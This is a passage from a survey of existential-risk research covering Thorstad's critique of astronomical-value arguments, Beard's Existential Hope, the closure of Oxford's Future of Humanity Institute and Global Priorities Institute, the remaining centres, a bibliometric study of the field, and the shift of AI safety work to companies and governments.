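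The next table shows how much the value of halving this century's risk depends on it. Every row starts from a risk of 20 per cent.

| How long the 20% risk lasts | Risk per century afterwards | Gain from halving this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| For ever | 20% | 0.5v |
| This century only | 1% | 10v |
| This century only | 0.01% | 1,000v |
| Ten centuries | 0.01% | about 135v |
| Fifty centuries | 0.01% | about 0.5v |

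Values are astronomical only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent a century and keeping it there would not be enough. The title of Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) is a little misleading, because a supporter of astronomical value can be as pessimistic as they like about this century if they are very optimistic about later ones.

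One possible reason for such optimism is that colonies on other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid or a nuclear war on Earth, though perhaps not from a hostile AI that could follow the settlers. Another is that people may become wiser, though so far their weapons have improved faster than their judgement. A third is that a superintelligent AI that shared our aims might prevent other disasters. Thorstad thinks the arguments that don't rely on AI are too weak to support the hypothesis in the form that the case for astronomical value needs. If he is right, that case depends on a particular forecast about AI, even for a donor who wants to reduce the risk from volcanoes or viruses.

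His opponents can reply that they don't need to be sure the third row is correct. A 1 per cent chance that it is contributes 10v to the expected gain, 20 times as much as the constant-risk model gives. This is a good answer for someone who goes by expected value, but it brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging, because the result now depends on an unlikely and extremely good future.

Thorstad's model undermines the assumption that a high risk of extinction, by itself, makes prevention more important than everything else. It does not weaken the case for preventing a catastrophe for the sake of people alive now. If an engineered virus could kill billions of them, governments should spend a great deal on stopping it, whatever they believe about the next thousand centuries.

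### Hope without a blueprint

In *Existential Hope* (2025), SJ Beard considers what people should want from the future as well as what they should fear. The title is Cotton-Barratt and Ord's term, but Beard starts from people's sense of powerlessness and looks for hopes they share. The publisher describes "collective wisdom" and "common humanity" as the means of dealing with the dangers.

Stephen Cherry (2025), reviewing the book for the *Church Times*, found it remarkably lucid. He notes that Beard spent a decade at the Cambridge centre and focused less on the science of risk than on the thinking that had put humanity in danger.

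Sharing hopes requires less agreement than sharing a utopia. A transhumanist and a farmer who wants her village to stay as it is can both hope that their grandchildren will have enough to eat and some say in how they live. They can work together on food stores or arms control without deciding whether people should settle the galaxy. Ord's Long Reflection would also postpone that decision, but its purpose is for humanity to make it eventually. People who share only some hopes might never make it, and could go on living in different ways.

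Some choices can't satisfy both the transhumanist and the farmer. Suppose machines cleverer than people would cure the transhumanist's diseases but leave the farmer's grandchildren with no say in how they live. The two would have to decide whether to build the machines, and the hopes they share wouldn't settle whether to give up the cures or the grandchildren's say.

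## 2020 to 2026: the closure of the Oxford institute and the centres that remain

Scholars who study questions as unusual as Thorstad's and Beard's depend on the few institutes willing to employ them. Oxford had two such institutes in 2020, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, but both had closed by August 2025.

### The freeze

Just before the pandemic, the Future of Humanity Institute had about 40 staff, and Sandberg recalls desks crammed into every available space. It also had plenty of money from Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, stopped it from hiring and raising funds. According to Ough, the hiring freeze occasionally eased after negotiation. But Sandberg says much of the 2018 grant remained unspent, partly because the faculty had so little capacity to process appointments.

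The institute's employment policy made a hiring freeze especially damaging. The institute hired people on contracts of two or three years so that it could take a chance on unusual candidates, and Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to about 30 per cent of its staff. If 30 per cent stayed on and nobody new arrived, a staff of 40 on three-year contracts would shrink to 12 in three years. The actual decline was less simple, but by June 2022 the institute was back to its 2017 size. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, had left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

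Staff had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. They jokingly called this amount of work "the Oxford". Early in the pandemic, the institute's researchers produced COVID-19 forecasts that reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the project, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A donor offered to pay, but the expansion never happened because the university found it too difficult to accept the grant, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers.

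The faculty had its own complaints about the institute's staff, who used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying for a guest's SIM card they had forgotten to cancel. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed the institute before moving to Cambridge, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff told Ough that they had asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and that Oxford had not welcomed this.

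In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built up the programme for young researchers, resigned. In his letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom considered it well-meaning but told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

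### Bostrom's email

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that someone was about to publish an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, he had written that he thought black people were less intelligent than white people. He had also used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the remark. Torres had found the email. Bostrom published the email himself with an apology, which Sandberg posted on Twitter.

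In his apology, Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair. But he took no position on whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, saying only that it was not his area of expertise. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as support for their claim that longtermism has eugenic motives. Some of the institute's staff also disapproved of the apology.

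Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and during that time he could not contact his colleagues or do anything for the institute. Ough reports that staff who wanted to know about the institute's future got no answers, because the university regarded its future as a matter for the director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

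Senior staff tried to save the institute. They considered hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. They also discussed moving the institute to the Faculty of Physics, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university, though many valued the Oxford name. None of these plans succeeded, and in late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who wanted his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April.

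### Why did Oxford close it?

Oxford has said little in public about the closure. It told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers how best to structure academic research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. The student newspaper Cherwell printed a different statement that called the decision "difficult". Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

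Bostrom blames a clash of cultures. He says the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them with another ancient philosopher 40 years later, while he wanted to hire quickly and change direction when a new question seemed important. Niel Bowerman, assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". By then the institute had grown larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

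Cherwell's report mentions the controversy over the email and Bankman-Fried's fraud. Neither can explain the freeze, which began about two years before FTX collapsed and Bostrom's email became public, but they could have influenced the decision to close. The suspension left the institute without its director for part of 2023, when it badly needed someone to negotiate for it. The evidence therefore fits a long administrative conflict that weakened the institute, followed by a scandal that made it harder to rescue. At a pub gathering that staff called the institute's wake, Toby Ord said its death had been "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause.

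However, most of this evidence comes from former staff. They told Ough that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. An account from the faculty might show that the institute caused more work, or more serious problems, than the example of the forgotten SIM card suggests.

### Successes, failures and lessons

Sandberg writes in his final report that the institute did best when it worked on subjects before they became fashionable and stayed with them. He concludes that long-term funding with few conditions is worth more than a large sum. He also credits researchers' curiosity about other disciplines, and administrators who understood the research and often took part in it. He lists among the institute's results a 2019 paper in which Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used fossil evidence to put an upper bound on the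 rate of extinction from natural hazards. This strengthened the case that most of the danger now comes from people. In 2021 the institute co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks.

He lists three failures, all in management: the institute invested too little in university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. His list does not include the problems that Cremer, who once worked there, and Kemp had raised, including vague definitions, unrepresentative values and dependence on a few donors.

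Sandberg writes that people from varied backgrounds improved the research, but that Oxford's rules made it nearly impossible to hire anyone without a conventional academic career. In some cases, this effectively prevented the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups. On his account, the university caused some of the field's narrowness, and giving the same institute more money would not have fixed that.

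He advises anyone starting a similar institute to tolerate eccentrics, hold few planning meetings and keep contracts short. The advice on contracts is a little inconsistent with asking donors for stability. He thinks short contracts selected people who loved the work over people who wanted a career. They may also have deterred people who couldn't afford to move every two or three years, and made it risky to disagree with whoever decided on extensions.

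### The second closure in Oxford

Many of the institute's former staff kept working on its questions. Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance, and Eric Drexler continued his own work on the subject. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company to try to build safe AI. Kulveit co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Sweden while finishing a book on the physical limits of what advanced civilisations could achieve. Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, about life after superintelligence has gone well, though he told Ough that he had not become more optimistic.

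The Global Priorities Institute would have been the natural place for some of them. Ough cites it as proof that an institute with similar interests could survive in the same faculty, and suggests that it was less zany and easier for other academics to understand. But it closed too, at the end of July 2025, 15 months after the Future of Humanity Institute. Its farewell page gives no reason, so the closure doesn't show whether behaving more conventionally would have saved the older institute.

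Eva Vivalt, an economist who took leave from the University of Toronto for the job, had succeeded Hilary Greaves, the founder of the Global Priorities Institute, as director. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credits Greaves with building a community of philosophers and economists around the subject. Over seven years the institute held 20 academic workshops and trained young economists who went on to universities including Berkeley, Chicago and MIT. It published the most influential defence of strong longtermism, by Greaves and MacAskill, and Thorstad's criticisms of the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value. In 2025 Greaves and Thorstad edited a book on longtermism with Jacob Barrett. The institute had funded both sides of the kind of disagreement that the signatories of the 2023 statement on pluralism had asked for.

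### Cambridge under new directors

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is now the oldest surviving university centre covering the whole field. It is part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with the Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. Those two centres work on AI, while the existential risk centre has a wider remit. Much of the institute's news in 2026 concerned AI and digital life, including an observatory for digital wellbeing.

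Its recent directors came from history and political science. Matthew Connelly, a historian of population control, took over in July 2023. S. M. Amadae, who came from the University of Helsinki, succeeded him in March 2025. Her Institute for Technology and Humanity profile, *Sonja Amadae*, lists her research topics as nuclear war, collective action on climate change, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. She helped run opinion polls on Finnish defence policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. With Shahar Avin, one of the centre's first recruits, she wrote about the risks of using machine learning in nuclear weapons systems. She is finishing a book on "computational tyranny", her term for how digital media increasingly envelop communication and social life.

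This research suits the approach that both Liu and colleagues and Avin and colleagues took before 2020. A failure of machine learning in a nuclear command system is hard to classify as either an AI risk or a nuclear risk. Someone who studies only AI or only missiles might overlook part of the problem, such as how little time a president has to decide or how the software fails.

In 2025 the centre also admitted the first students to a master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience. Teaching gives a centre a role that other parts of a university recognise, and students who have paid for a course are harder to dismiss than researchers on short contracts. Bostrom had kept teaching out of his institute so that its staff could think without interruption. This helped produce the institute's ideas but left it with fewer ties to the rest of Oxford.

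### The other centres

Most other groups in the field are small, and several are charities outside any university.

| Centre | People | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Paul Edwards, director in 2023 | Conferences and research within a centre for international security |
| Centre for apocalyptic and post-apocalyptic studies, Heidelberg | Thomas Meier, director in 2023 | How people imagine the end of the world and what comes after it |
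| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Seth Baum | Risk analysis and ethics, including the value of ecosystems |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | David Denkenberger, Florian Ulrich Jehn | Food after disasters that block sunlight or cut off supplies |
| Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | Mónica Ulloa Ruiz | Policy for Spanish-speaking countries |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Founded by the former Oxford team | Policy and institutions for advanced AI |
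| Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, Sweden | Anders Sandberg | Long-run futures and their limits |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Outside experts, including Johan Rockström | Regular reports on catastrophic risks for a wide audience |

People move between these groups and write together. In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022), a paper from Stanford's conference proceedings, Vicky Chuqiao Yang and Sandberg point out that the outcome of many disasters depends on how well groups perform. A government may have good scientists and still respond badly if nobody passes on what they know. Yang and Sandberg therefore wanted the field to learn from research on collective intelligence, which studies how groups, from markets to swarms of robots, solve problems.

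The foundation's reports include contributions from scientists outside the field's centres. According to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns*, Rockström and Fatima Denton contributed to a section on the stability of the Earth system, and the ecologist David Obura contributed to one on ecological collapse. Few people at the field's centres work on ecological collapse.

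### Counting the field

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic attempt to measure the literature. A July 2024 search of OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, found 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". Annual output grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

They sorted the documents by "bibliographic coupling", which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less the more documents cite it. If 500 documents cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, it adds 1/500 to the link between any two of them, while a paper on growing seaweed that only two documents cite adds 1/2. This prevents a few famous works from making all the documents in the field look similar.

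About half the documents shared too few references with the rest to be part of the network. Jehn and colleagues then discarded groups of papers that used "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, such as a threat to one patient's life. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology.

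Until 2010 the foundations and governance clusters dominated. Research then spread more evenly across subjects, and a cluster on food security appeared in 2015. This supports Beard and Torres's claim that the field broadened. But AI still accounts for around a quarter of publications in most years, with climate change close behind.

Nuclear war has no cluster of its own. Jehn and colleagues contrast the field's interests with a study by Boyd and Wilson, who found that 69 per cent of references to existential hazards in the United Nations' digital library concerned nuclear war. Jehn and colleagues also found surprisingly little on ecosystem collapse. Both subjects had established research communities before the term "existential risk" existed, and those researchers have little reason to use it. Different vocabulary therefore explains part of the gap, but a scholar who reads only the field's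 own papers will still learn too little about nuclear war.

People in the United States and Britain contribute about 60 per cent of the publications, and most of the rest come from other rich countries, including Germany, Australia and Canada. About 75 per cent of authors are men, including all ten of the most prolific. Baum and Denkenberger have published the most. Many of the leading authors worked at four institutions: ALLFED, Baum's institute, the Cambridge centre and Bostrom's institute in Oxford, which has since closed.

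These figures have limits. Software inferred each author's gender from their first name. The search also missed relevant papers that use neither term, including one Jehn co-wrote on feeding people with seaweed after a nuclear war. Much technical work on AI appears only on internet forums, which the catalogue doesn't cover. Because the search took place less than three months after the Oxford closure, it can't show what the field lost.

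The method also failed to connect some works by the field's critics to the main network. Jehn and colleagues found Cremer and Kemp's "Democratising Risk", Schuster and Woods's *Calamity Theory*, and papers by Thorstad and Kasirzadeh by going through the unconnected documents by hand. Cremer and Kemp discuss Bostrom and Ord at length, so they must share many references with other scholars. Jehn and colleagues say that OpenAlex sometimes has wrong or missing reference lists, which is a more likely explanation than that the critics work in isolation.

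The reviewers, who included Kemp, were describing their own field. Several came from ALLFED or the Cambridge centre, and Open Philanthropy paid for the work. They published their data and code, so others can check the counts. Their recommendations are more debatable. They want conferences outside Britain and the United States, and they suggest that scholars use "global catastrophic risk" as the field's main label because people also talk about existential risks to a company or an industry. The new label would make papers easier to find, but it would also make the founding idea of lost potential less prominent, which Bostrom's followers may not accept.

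### AI research moves elsewhere

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, leading AI companies, government agencies, charities and specialised university centres now pursue topics that once had a precarious place in a single philosophy department. The change is clearest in AI safety. Jan Leike spent time at the institute and then helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Companies use this method in every major language model. Leike later led research at OpenAI on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, and then moved to Anthropic. Owain Evans, also at the institute, worked with two of its research scholars on a test of whether models answer truthfully. Major developers still use the test.

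Governments now work on the subject too. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. It can test companies' models before release and pay technical staff to do so, which a small university centre would struggle to match. Even when it was best funded, Bostrom's institute had to fit new recruits into Oxford's pay scales.

A rough comparison suggests how small the academic part has become. Jehn and colleagues counted fewer than 40 papers a year on AI, a quarter of 150 publications, while Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI in 2025 alone. The two figures measure different things, and much of the research that such grants support never reaches a journal. Jehn and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to collect research on AI alignment, which found that only a small fraction had appeared through ordinary academic channels. They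 would like more of it in journals or public archives, where people outside the community can find and check it.

The companies' advantage is that their researchers can change how a model is trained and see what happens, while a philosopher in Cambridge usually has to work with the finished product. But company researchers' jobs also depend on the company's success, so they can study how to make the next model safer more easily than they can argue publicly that nobody should build it. University researchers have to worry about donors, as Cremer found, but their salaries don't depend on selling the model.

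Company and government AI teams also have little reason to ask whether a given sum would save more lives if spent on food stores instead of AI safety. To answer that, researchers have to compare dangers that different experts study and ask how one might make another worse. Testing Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm", for example, requires specialists in power grids and politics as well as AI. A field with a few dozen people at several small centres can bring those specialists together, though it can't test every new model.
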